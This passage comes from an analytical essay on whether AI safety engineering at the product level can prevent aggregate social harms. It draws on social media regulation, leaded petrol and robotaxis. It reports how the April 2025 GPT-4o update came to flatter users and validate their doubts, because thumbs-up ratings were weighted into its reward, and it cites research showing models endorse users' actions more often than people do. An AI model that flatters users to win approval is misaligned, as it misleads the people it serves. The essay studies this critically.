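| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive features | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen breaks (also at night), adapt the recommender |
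| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive features | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, less engagement-driven ranking |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos | Stop using viewing time to recommend videos, rely more on stated preferences, make controls easier to use, test the algorithm regularly |

In February, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often users opened it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission also thought that TikTok's existing tools did little good, because users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parents needed time and skill to set up the controls. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless"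 and said the company would challenge them (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

Dayanç (2026) reports in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* that the Commission made similar complaints about Meta in July. Meta's spokesman Ben Walters replied that the findings did not properly account for the steps the company had taken to protect teenagers, and pointed to the special accounts Instagram introduced for them in 2024. Radio Svoboda reported his reply, citing Politico, in *Єврокомісія попередньо встановила, що соцмережі Meta «викликають звикання» й порушують закони ЄС*.

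The November findings concern the ranking itself. If someone watches several videos about weight loss, TikTok treats this as interest and shows her more. She can press a "not interested" button, but the algorithm gives more weight to how long she watches than to what she asks for, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. The Commission wants TikTok to give viewing time zero weight in the scoring formula for feeds and explicit choices more. TikTok answered that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users already have direct control of what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

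A senior EU official admitted that the case was aimed at TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed*. This makes the comparison with leaded petrol difficult. A refiner that removed the lead still sold nearly as much petrol, but TikTok sells advertisers the time that users spend watching. Viewing time is probably also TikTok's most plentiful evidence of what users enjoy, since most people watch far more videos than they like or comment on. If the feed became duller because TikTok stopped using that evidence, users would lose something too.

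The same users can already get a feed without personal recommendations. The Act requires large platforms to offer one, and TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, as Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations* describes. Reportedly only about 0.2% of TikTok users choose it. This figure is better evidence that an option in a menu will not change an aggregate harm than that users are content with the default. Users have to find the setting first, and the alternative feed leaves out the topics they have asked for.

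The Commission also has not shown by experiment that its changes would make people feel better. The experiments with re-ranked feeds reduced hostile posts and barely reduced use, but they had hardly any effect on well-being. However, those researchers mostly studied adults and politics, and a teenager with an eating disorder who keeps seeing diet videos may respond differently. TikTok could find out by randomly assigning some users to a feed that ignores viewing time and asking them a few months later how they were doing.

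### Meta's settlement with the states

In the United States, Meta agreed to changes before a court could order them. Four states, acting for a larger group that had sued in 2023, took the company to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, five months after the Los Angeles verdict. They accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and of hiding the risks. On 26 August, in the trial's second week, Meta settled with 47 states and several other jurisdictions without admitting wrongdoing. New Mexico, Texas and Florida did not join, and the deal still needed a federal court's approval when the states announced it, according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*.

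Under the agreement, people under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta will silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts on minors' posts and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, as WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports. Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed without personal recommendations. Within a year, Meta must develop ways to tell children, teenagers and adults apart, and an independent auditor will have access to its data and staff.

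The time limit is more like New York's toll than a catalytic converter, because it reduces use. But Meta can build the limit into the app, whereas a carmaker in 1960 had no practical way to ration driving at rush hour. With software, a limit on use can therefore also be a change to the product.

Defaults also matter. The Commission complained that parents had to make an effort to switch TikTok's controls on. Under the settlement, parents have to switch the limits off, so children with busy parents stay protected. The default also helps with the harm of being left out, since a girl who leaves Instagram at midnight misses little if her friends have to leave too, although they may all go to TikTok instead.

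The agreement leaves infinite scroll alone, as the privacy researcher Jennifer King points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a campaign group, objected that the agreement still relies too heavily on parents when Meta could have changed the default algorithm. Meta does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute expected that the states would have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, outside researchers will find it hard to check whether the changes work, whereas anyone with the right instruments could measure lead and CFCs.

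Common Dreams reports that the settlement is worth at most $17.1 billion over ten years, while Gulf News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that Meta put it at $18 billion. At $17.1 billion, the payments would average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

Meta said it would release 30% of the settlement, about $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and pay the same amount between them, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Since $5.3 billion is 30% of about $17.7 billion, Meta seems to have used its own larger total. Bansal and Hendrix, citing the agreement's text, describe $12 billion in guaranteed payments and roughly $5 billion that depends on rivals, and they count Snap among those rivals. If these rivals accept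 equivalent duties, the default limit for teenagers on Meta's apps falls from two hours to one, and the night block gets longer.

These terms come close to an admission that one company can't fix the problem alone. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that success depended on "all other social media platforms following Meta's lead". He has an obvious interest in restricting his competitors, but his point is the same as DuPont's about CFCs. A teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram can immediately open TikTok, so Meta would lose her attention, possibly without any benefit to her.

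However, the settlement gives rivals little reason to join. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol faced limits on trade, but a platform that stays out of Meta's deal keeps its money and may pick up Meta's younger users at midnight. Pressure to join has to come from elsewhere, such as further lawsuits. The states that settled have a financial reason to sue, since an agreement with the other platforms would release Meta's remaining $5 billion and bring in new money.

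The European Commission is demanding more. A spokesperson said on 3 September that it would not accept a deal with "just one or two safety measures" and that the companies had not yet offered anything that would let it close its case, according to Eunews. The Commission also plans to go beyond design changes, with proposals to keep children under 13 off social media and allow only limited, supervised access until 15, The Straits Times reports.

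| Harm | Product change tried | What else was needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead from petrol | Unleaded petrol | Limits on all refiners, other ways to prevent knock | Average lead in Americans' blood fell 78% by 1988–1991 |
| Smog from exhaust | Catalytic converters | Limits for all new cars, unleaded petrol | Hydrocarbon vapours in Los Angeles down about 98% in 50 years, ozone still over the limit |
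| Loss of the ozone layer | Other refrigerants | A treaty, trade restrictions, money for poorer countries | About 99% of the controlled substances gone, full recovery expected by about 2066 |
| Congestion | None that lasts, because new trips fill the space | A charge for driving at busy times | 11% fewer vehicles entering New York's zone in the first year |
| Jobs lost to robots | Safer robots, which prevent injuries but not job loss | Retraining, income support, wage insurance | Some help for workers displaced by trade, but robots alone don't qualify anyone |
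| Nicotine addiction | Vapes and pouches | A test of each new product's effect on the whole population | Mixed, with older cigarettes exempt and many unauthorised vapes on sale |
| Compulsive use of feeds by teenagers | Time limits, night blocks, hidden like counts | Age checks, parents, agreement from rival platforms | Not yet known |
| "Rabbit holes" on TikTok | Ranking without viewing time (proposed) | A final decision by the Commission | Not yet known |

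## What product-level AI safety engineering covers

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on ideal responses that people or other models wrote. They then give it prompts, score its responses with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful, safe or popular with users, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model's final behavior depends on which signals the engineers chose and how they weighted them, much as TikTok's feed depends on how much weight the company gives to viewing time.

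The score is usually for a single response, although developers also reward models for finishing a longer task, such as repairing a program. The score doesn't depend on how many other people get a similar response.

### From the test set to the release decision

OpenAI also lists the checks it ran before a launch in 2025. Staff tested the model on questions about mathematics, coding and ordinary conversation, and experts chatted with it to judge its behavior. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. It checked whether its most capable models could help with a severe cyberattack or a biological weapon, and had people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behavior from them (red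 teaming).

The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. This test comes closest to measuring an effect on users, but it averages the reactions of individuals scattered across the world, so it can't show what happens to a school when every pupil has the model.

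Developers also add filters to a model, usually smaller models that read each message or reply and block dangerous ones. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one such system cut the success rate of a set of artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

After release, companies monitor accounts for abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property* that such monitoring is easier than building good judgement into the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account, and perhaps at an attack that has already happened, whereas the model has to judge each query as it arrives.

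Release thresholds apply to a whole model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the frameworks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by 2024. DeepMind set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, beyond which a model might pose heightened risk without extra safeguards. OpenAI's list included persuasion until April 2025, when the company dropped it from the framework and left it to its usage policies and rules for model behavior. DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation that September.

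| Practice | What developers examine | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One response or one task | Was this answer correct and polite? | How similar are the answers that millions of people get? |
| Capability and misuse tests | One task or one conversation | Can the model help a novice make a known pathogen? | Do people who rely on the model for years lose skills? |
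| Filters | One message or reply | Is this a request for a weapon? | What do millions of harmless requests add up to? |
| Monitoring | One account, or several linked ones | Is this customer running a scam? | What do honest customers do to a job market? |
| Release thresholds | One model | Has its hacking ability passed the limit? | What do all companies' models do together? |

Some properties of answers, such as how similar they are to each other, can't be seen in any single answer. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better on average, but those stories were also more similar to each other than the stories written without them.

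Products that use the same model can also share its errors. Suppose ten employers use ten different programs to screen job applicants, and each program wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same program, the chance is one in ten. An auditor who examined any one employer would find a 10% error rate in both cases. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that sharing a program can make hiring worse overall, even if the shared program is more accurate than what each employer would otherwise have used.

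A developer could easily measure variety by collecting a thousand answers to the same question and comparing them. Measuring skills is harder because someone has to follow users for months, ideally with a comparison group. To learn about employment, a developer would need data from companies that don't have to share it.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's safety depends on the context in which people use it, so with a few exceptions, nobody can judge it by examining the model alone. Their main example is the phishing email, an ordinary email that urges the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to when it writes the email. To reliably prevent such emails, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write any emails, including honest marketing.

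They see the same pattern in disinformation. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise true news stories for someone who then added misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading posts did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

In "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They would keep red teaming, but use it to warn defenders of what attackers will soon be able to do. They argue that outsiders should lead it, because a developer that finds a danger it can't fix has to admit that it is releasing a dangerous product, which gives it a reason not to look.

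Their argument is mainly about misuse, which includes students cheating on homework. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and toxic language. Within misuse, they make exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured consented. They leave overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice outside their argument, and think it does make sense to study models for that problem. They also say they aren't arguing that aligning or red teaming models is useless.

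One of their examples is now dated. In 2024 they argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part of making a bioweapon was the laboratory work. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released models with stronger safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would substantially help a novice. Two developers therefore found a measurement of the model itself informative enough to act on, though this doesn't prove that the models would have given that help.

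Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreeing with several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejecting their blanket claim. He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that choosing between them takes skill and care. Because Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the two sides differ mostly in emphasis. A company can both train its model to refuse to produce sexual images of children and help email providers catch phishing.

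Aggregate harm raises a problem that neither side discusses at length. In the phishing example, the model lacks information about one user's intentions. With that information, it could refuse the criminal and help the marketer. But suppose a million honest job applicants ask for help with cover letters, and employers stop reading the letters because they all sound competent. Even complete information about every applicant would not include this change. The developer can at least count the requests, but it would have to look beyond its product to find out what employers did.

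### Dobbe's objection to the International AI Safety Report

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts published in January 2025, defined a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as a user interface or content filters, and defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs. Roel Dobbe, who applied Nancy Leveson's lessons to AI in 2022, objects in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that this definition of a system leaves out the user, the operator and the organisation, and therefore remedies such as training requirements, work protocols and bans.

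Dobbe argues that the experts were really discussing the reliability of models, which, according to Leveson's first lesson, is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a government can use accurate facial recognition to persecute a minority. Engineers should therefore start with the safety needs of a particular setting and work out from them what the model must do. He says developers of general-purpose models do the reverse by building the model first and adding corrections afterwards.

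He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that people in safety-critical work should often choose simpler, more specialised tools. He also expects product safety standards under the EU's AI Act to fall short because they focus on technical measures.

McDermid and colleagues offer some evidence from engineering practice that a product's dangers depend on where it is used. The same humanoid robot poses different dangers in a care home and in a factory. They also found that even an electric motor is difficult to assess without knowing where it will be fitted, as car engineers have tried to do with parts, because one manufacturer may put a motor on each wheel and another only on the rear axle. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

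Their paper also describes a change in car safety that is directly relevant to technologies that work as designed. Engineers used to concentrate on failures and assume that a car was safe if it did what they intended. When automated driving arrived, they began to assess the "safety of the intended function", meaning whether a system is safe when nothing in it fails. Such an assessment ought to catch accidents like Uber's fatal crash in 2018, in which the software followed a bad specification. But it still deals with collisions rather than harms such as traffic jams.

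Dobbe is right that the 2025 report defined a system narrowly, although he acknowledges that it recommended system safety methods and listed risks to labour markets and the environment. His alternative is most convincing for a hospital or an airline, which can list the losses it wants to prevent. It gives less guidance to a company whose model hundreds of millions of people use for everything from recipes to divorce, and telling them all to use narrower tools is unrealistic. He does mention that when developers make AI more efficient, its price falls and people use more of it, so total energy use need not fall. This effect is similar to that of safer cars on American roads.

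### How much should "safety" cover?

Widening the meaning of "safety" has drawbacks. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual expansion of words such as "bullying" and "trauma". Safety engineers traditionally called a system safe if it posed no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment, and they counted bodily injury and severe psychological damage as harm to health. In AI, people now also use the word to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as low mood or overuse of a chatbot.

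After the first international AI summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared AI safety with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine the agency also having to prevent discrimination and deal with layoffs. ISO's robot standard has stayed focused on physical harm, and this clear scope is probably one reason it works.

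Fearnley and Habli take no side. They think a wider meaning of "safety" encourages people to look for overlooked harms, but that the word stops being useful if everything is a safety issue. They also cite a warning about "safetywashing", where a company presents an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, which is easier when the word is vague.

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding psychological harm to the traditional list of harms but leaving out systemic harm, such as the erosion of democratic norms. Systemic effects are indirect, take years and depend on politics and economics, so the usual methods for identifying and estimating risks don't work for them. Those methods suit psychological harm better. For example, an engineer can put a toxic reply in the centre of a diagram, with its causes and preventive measures on one side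 and its consequences and remedies on the other.

Their main precedent is social media, which they think showed regulators that psychological harm belongs in safety law. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological". They call the evidence that social media harms users' mental health ample, which is too strong given how much researchers disagree about its effects on teenagers. Engineers can still investigate a risk before anyone has settled how large it is.

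In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the field has no consensus on what counts as AI safety, and propose that it should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. A narrower definition can lead people to overlook some problems, since the definition influences who gets funding and whom governments consult.

The practical disagreement is smaller if every safety claim comes with a list of the harms it covers. Engineers in the nuclear and transport industries already write safety cases, which use structured arguments and evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025) proposes cases for AI that treat safety alongside privacy and equity and make the trade-offs explicit. A reader could then see that a case covered injuries and privacy but not, say, employment.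 Calling job loss a safety problem would not give engineers any new way to prevent it, but if the case didn't mention it, customers could assume that somebody had checked.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because users' short-term approval had influenced it too much. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

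The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If engineers add the thumbs-up chance to the score with a weight of 0.3, the candid answer wins by 0.95 to 0.87. With a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer wins by 1.23 to 1.15. As with comments on Facebook, the result depends on the weight.

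OpenAI's tests mostly gave good results, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI trusted the positive results and launched the model. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first explanation, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

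Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

This episode partly supports product engineering, because the fault was visible in individual conversations, a better test could have found it, and the company largely reversed it within five days. A carmaker that had caused suburban sprawl could not undo it this way. But the fault was serious because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they all got the same default personality.

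Milder flattery may be harder to remove because users like it. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, but they also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. An A/B test based on user ratings would therefore favour the model that made people less willing to make peace, and it would leave out the other person in the conflict, who doesn't rate the answers.

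### Asking the model to consider everyone

Anthropic has tried to put some aggregate reasoning into the model itself. On 21 January 2026 it published a new version of *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, including to create training examples and rank responses.

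Claude usually can't check who has sent a message, so Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. If 1,000 people ask which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and one of them wants to hurt somebody, Claude should still answer. The information protects the other 999 and tells that one person little they couldn't read on a label. But Claude should refuse to explain how to spread a deadly virus, even if only one in a million people asking meant harm.

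This method adds up separate harms, so it suits what an earlier section called proportional harm. It can sometimes help with interactive harm too. If 10,000 tourists ask for a quiet beach and all get the same honest recommendation, the beach will be crowded. A model that treated its reply as a policy could spread its recommendations over several beaches. But it would need a rough estimate of how many people were asking, and it couldn't control what other companies' models recommended. Varying its answers also wouldn't restore a copywriter's lost job.

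Anthropic also asks Claude to protect the institutions that let a society govern itself. It reasons that people trying to seize power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI could do their work, that check would disappear, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as a conscientious official might. It also doesn't want people to depend on Claude in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. These passages address structural risk more directly than most product specifications do, but they can only affect Claude's part in it, and a would-be dictator could use a different model.

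There is little public evidence about how well any of this works. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match its constitution, which applies only to mainline Claude models. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, whose article is summarised in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, thinks the company should have explained more about how the constitution is used in training. Third-party notes, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, list "societal structures" among seven themes in a test of whether Claude follows the constitution. A good result would show only that the model behaves well in the test conversations. Nobody appears to have measured whether institutions are any stronger as a result.

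### Studying the whole user base

Developers have started to study their records of user conversations, which are more numerous than any outside researcher could collect. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The company also estimated that a new version of its model gave 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory responses across several kinds of mental health conversation. It added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

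These figures measure how often distressed people talk to ChatGPT and how it answers them. They don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone more or less distressed, because among so many users, a large number would be suicidal even if they had never used it. To estimate an effect, OpenAI would have to compare similar people who received different versions of the product and ask how they were doing some months later.

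In a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab (Fang et al., 2025), nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or voice and to a type of conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

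Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used a model to sort about 1.5 million Claude conversations, looking for ones that might weaken people's control over their own lives. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in roughly one in 1,300. Users tended to rate conversations with such potential more highly than others, so ratings are again a poor guide. The study measured potential, not what happened to the users, and because it covered only one company's conversations, we can't learn much from it about people who also use other chatbots.

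Anthropic's first Economic Index report in February 2025 classified 57% of use as helping a person with a task and 43% as doing the task for them. This helps identify which occupations to watch, but like every study that relies on conversations alone, it can't show whether an employer then hired fewer trainees. Usage studies have helped companies find problems and change their products, but they have yet to produce good evidence that a change reduced harm across a whole population.

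### Robotaxis

Self-driving taxis make it unusually easy to see the gap between how safe each car is and the cars' total effect, because researchers have evidence on both. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), of the robotaxi company Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human at the wheel by January 2025. Per mile, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers in the same cities (plausible range 39% to 99%), and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles to September 2025, are similar.

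Waymo did this research on its own product, but it published its methods and much of the data. Swiss Re, an insurer, also found far fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers. Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison, because at the national rate human drivers would cause only one or two deaths in 127 million miles.

To find out how people might use self-driving cars if they owned them, Mustapha Harb and colleagues (2018) gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for up to 60 hours in a week. The chauffeur could drive them around or run errands without them, much as a self-driving car could. Their cars travelled 83% more miles than in an ordinary week, and the chauffeur drove some of the extra miles alone. In a later experiment with 43 households around Sacramento, miles travelled rose by 60%, and more than half of the increase came from trips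 without any member of the household. People also walked, cycled and used public transport less.

Thirteen people are far too few for a precise estimate, and 43 households are not many. Participants may have saved up errands for the free week. They also drove in normal traffic, whereas a whole city of such cars would create congestion that discouraged some trips. On the other hand, a week is too short for people to move house in response. Over several years, people who could sleep or work in the car might choose to live further away, which is how earlier gains in travel speed spread American cities out.

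Combining the two kinds of evidence gives a rough estimate of the overall effect. If every car had 85% fewer serious crashes per mile and people drove 60% more, total serious crashes would still fall by about three-quarters (0.15 × 1.6 = 0.24). That large gain would be a good reason to want the technology, but the roads would also have to carry 60% more traffic. A safety case could be correct in every detail without mentioning the extra traffic, because the risk per mile doesn't depend on whether the trip was worth making or whether anyone was in the car.

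A taxi fleet differs from private cars because passengers pay for each trip and several households can share one vehicle. Even so, the nearest precedent, ride-hailing, is discouraging. Gregory Erhardt and colleagues (2019) estimated that weekday traffic delay in San Francisco rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016, and would have risen by only 22% without Uber, Lyft and similar services.

Waymo has already had one problem that appeared only when many cars did the same thing at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. A single request is a sensible precaution, but that evening the requests piled up, and cars waiting in the road for answers added to the congestion. Waymo said it would update its software to give the cars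 more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

Waymo could fix that because it owned the cars and their programming caused the delay. Extra driving would come from passengers who wanted rides, and a company paid by the ride has no reason to discourage them. A city could instead charge for each mile, with a higher rate for empty cars, as New York already charges human drivers to enter Manhattan.

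## The argument from these precedents to AI, premise by premise

Robotaxis are cars, so the history of cars applies to them fairly directly. Applying that history to chatbots and other AI takes a longer argument, which has four premises:

1. Feeds, cars and factory robots worked, taken one at a time, and met the safety rules of their day.
2. The main harm they did to society came from scale and incentives.
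3. Changing the product alone did not remove that harm.
4. AI resembles them in the respects that matter.

The conclusion is that product-level AI safety engineering cannot by itself prevent such harm. Even if every premise were true, three cases could make this likely but not certain, though most of the dispute is about the premises.

### Did the products really work?

People who blame bad design reject the claim that feeds worked. A feed's objective is part of its design, just as brakes are part of a car's design, and Facebook's engineers chose how many points a comment was worth. If the engineers chose badly, the product was faulty from the start, even though it did what they had specified.

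Many AI safety engineers are trying to prevent the same kind of fault, which they call misalignment. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, even describes a misaligned system as one that works as designed or commanded.

The objection works well against the example of feeds but badly against cars and robots, which did what their buyers wanted. Milli and colleagues found the extra hostility in Twitter's ranking by checking one user's feed at a time, so a test of a single unit could have caught it.

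"Met the safety rules of their day" is also too easy a standard, since early cars and feeds had so few rules to meet. AI developers already run tests that no law requires, so the failure of such minimal rules is weak evidence about those tests. The premise would be more useful if it said that no feasible test of one unit, however strict, would have revealed the harm. That is true of traffic jams and jobs lost to robots, but false of car crashes and much of the hostility in feeds.

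### How much of the harm came from scale and incentives?

The word "main" is hard to defend for cars, because most of the deaths they cause come from crashes, which engineers can study by testing one car. Other causes also contributed to the harms people blame on these technologies. For example, rising incomes contributed to sprawl, and Chinese imports contributed to the loss of factory jobs.

A defender can drop the word "main" without weakening the argument much, because it requires only a substantial harm that came from scale and incentives, and congestion is one.

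The argument could be sound even if Glaeser and Kahn are right that cars left most families better off, because it is about whether work on the product prevented a harm, not whether the harm outweighed the benefits. But anyone who uses the argument to recommend a policy has to count the benefits. If the only way to avoid sprawl had been to do without cars, most people would probably have accepted the sprawl.

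Scale and incentives are also separate causes of harm. CFCs did their damage through the scale of their use. Nobody gained from a thinner ozone layer, and switching to a different gas largely solved the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the systemic harm from AI to come from people and organisations that use it to advance their own interests, with AI amplifying existing instabilities. A company that wants to cut its wage bill will still want to do so after a developer fixes the model it uses.

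### Could a better product have removed it?

Engineers removed lead from petrol and replaced CFCs, so changing a product can remove an aggregate harm. Whether this refutes the third premise depends on what "alone" means. If it means that no redesign would have been enough, the premise is false for lead and CFCs, though it still looks true for congestion. If it means that companies did not adopt the redesign until governments made them, the premise is true for lead and CFCs.

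This ambiguity matters for AI because the two situations need different remedies. If a harmless version of a product exists but is unprofitable, the remedy is a rule that makes every company sell it. If no version is harmless, the remedy is something like a road toll or wage insurance. Anyone who cites the precedents as an argument against product work has to say which situation AI is in, and the answer may well differ from one harm to another. A chatbot's flattery looks more like lead, an example of the first situation, while a translator's loss of clients looks more like congestion, an example of the second.

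No large platform has yet ranked every user's feed mainly by what users say they want, so the history of feeds shows more about what companies chose to do than about what engineers could have done.

### Cases picked in hindsight

Feeds, cars and robots are among the precedents because people already blamed them for harm. Suppose 100 technologies passed their safety tests and came into wide use, and five of them did great aggregate harm. Someone who picks three examples from those five will find harm every time, although the rate is 5%. Nobody seems to have listed the real technologies that passed their tests and came into wide use, and checked how many did great harm, so the real rate is unknown.

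It is easy to find technologies that billions of people have used without any obvious large social harm, such as spectacles, bicycles and washing machines. Looking back, we also miss harms that somebody prevented. American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of its sonic booms, before any airline had a supersonic service, so people don't now cite supersonic airliners as a technology that disrupted sleep on a large scale.

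People forget false alarms too. In 1954 a US Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether comic books turned children into delinquents, and the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham testified that the comics did great harm. Carol Tilley (2012) went through his papers and found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

This selection matters little if the precedents are only meant to refute the idea that safe units always add up to a safe society, since one counterexample is enough for that. Predicting that AI will cause such harm requires either a reliable rate of harm or a mechanism that AI shares with the earlier cases. A defender of the argument could narrow the comparison to technologies that changed nearly every industry, such as steam power, electricity and the combustion engine. Those did far more damage than spectacles, through coal smoke alone, but they also brought much of modern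 prosperity. There are too few of them to give a reliable rate, so the argument has to rely on a shared mechanism.

### AI and social media

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make the most detailed comparison between AI and social media feeds in *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024). They name five attributes of social media that harmed society and that AI also has. Advertising led platforms to put engagement first. Surveillance followed, because advertisers wanted proof that platforms could target individuals. Virality rewarded outrage, lock-in made it hard to leave, and monopolisation left users with few alternatives. Schneier and Sanders want governments to limit how companies use these attributes, though they consider none of them bad in itself.

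The point about advertising applies well to chatbots. Many people have learned to scroll past the ads in search results, but a user can't easily tell whether a chatbot recommends a toaster because it suits her or because the manufacturer paid. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for some American users. It labels the ads and keeps them separate from the answers, which is much less worrying than a paid recommendation inside an answer, but OpenAI faces the business pressure that Schneier and Sanders described.

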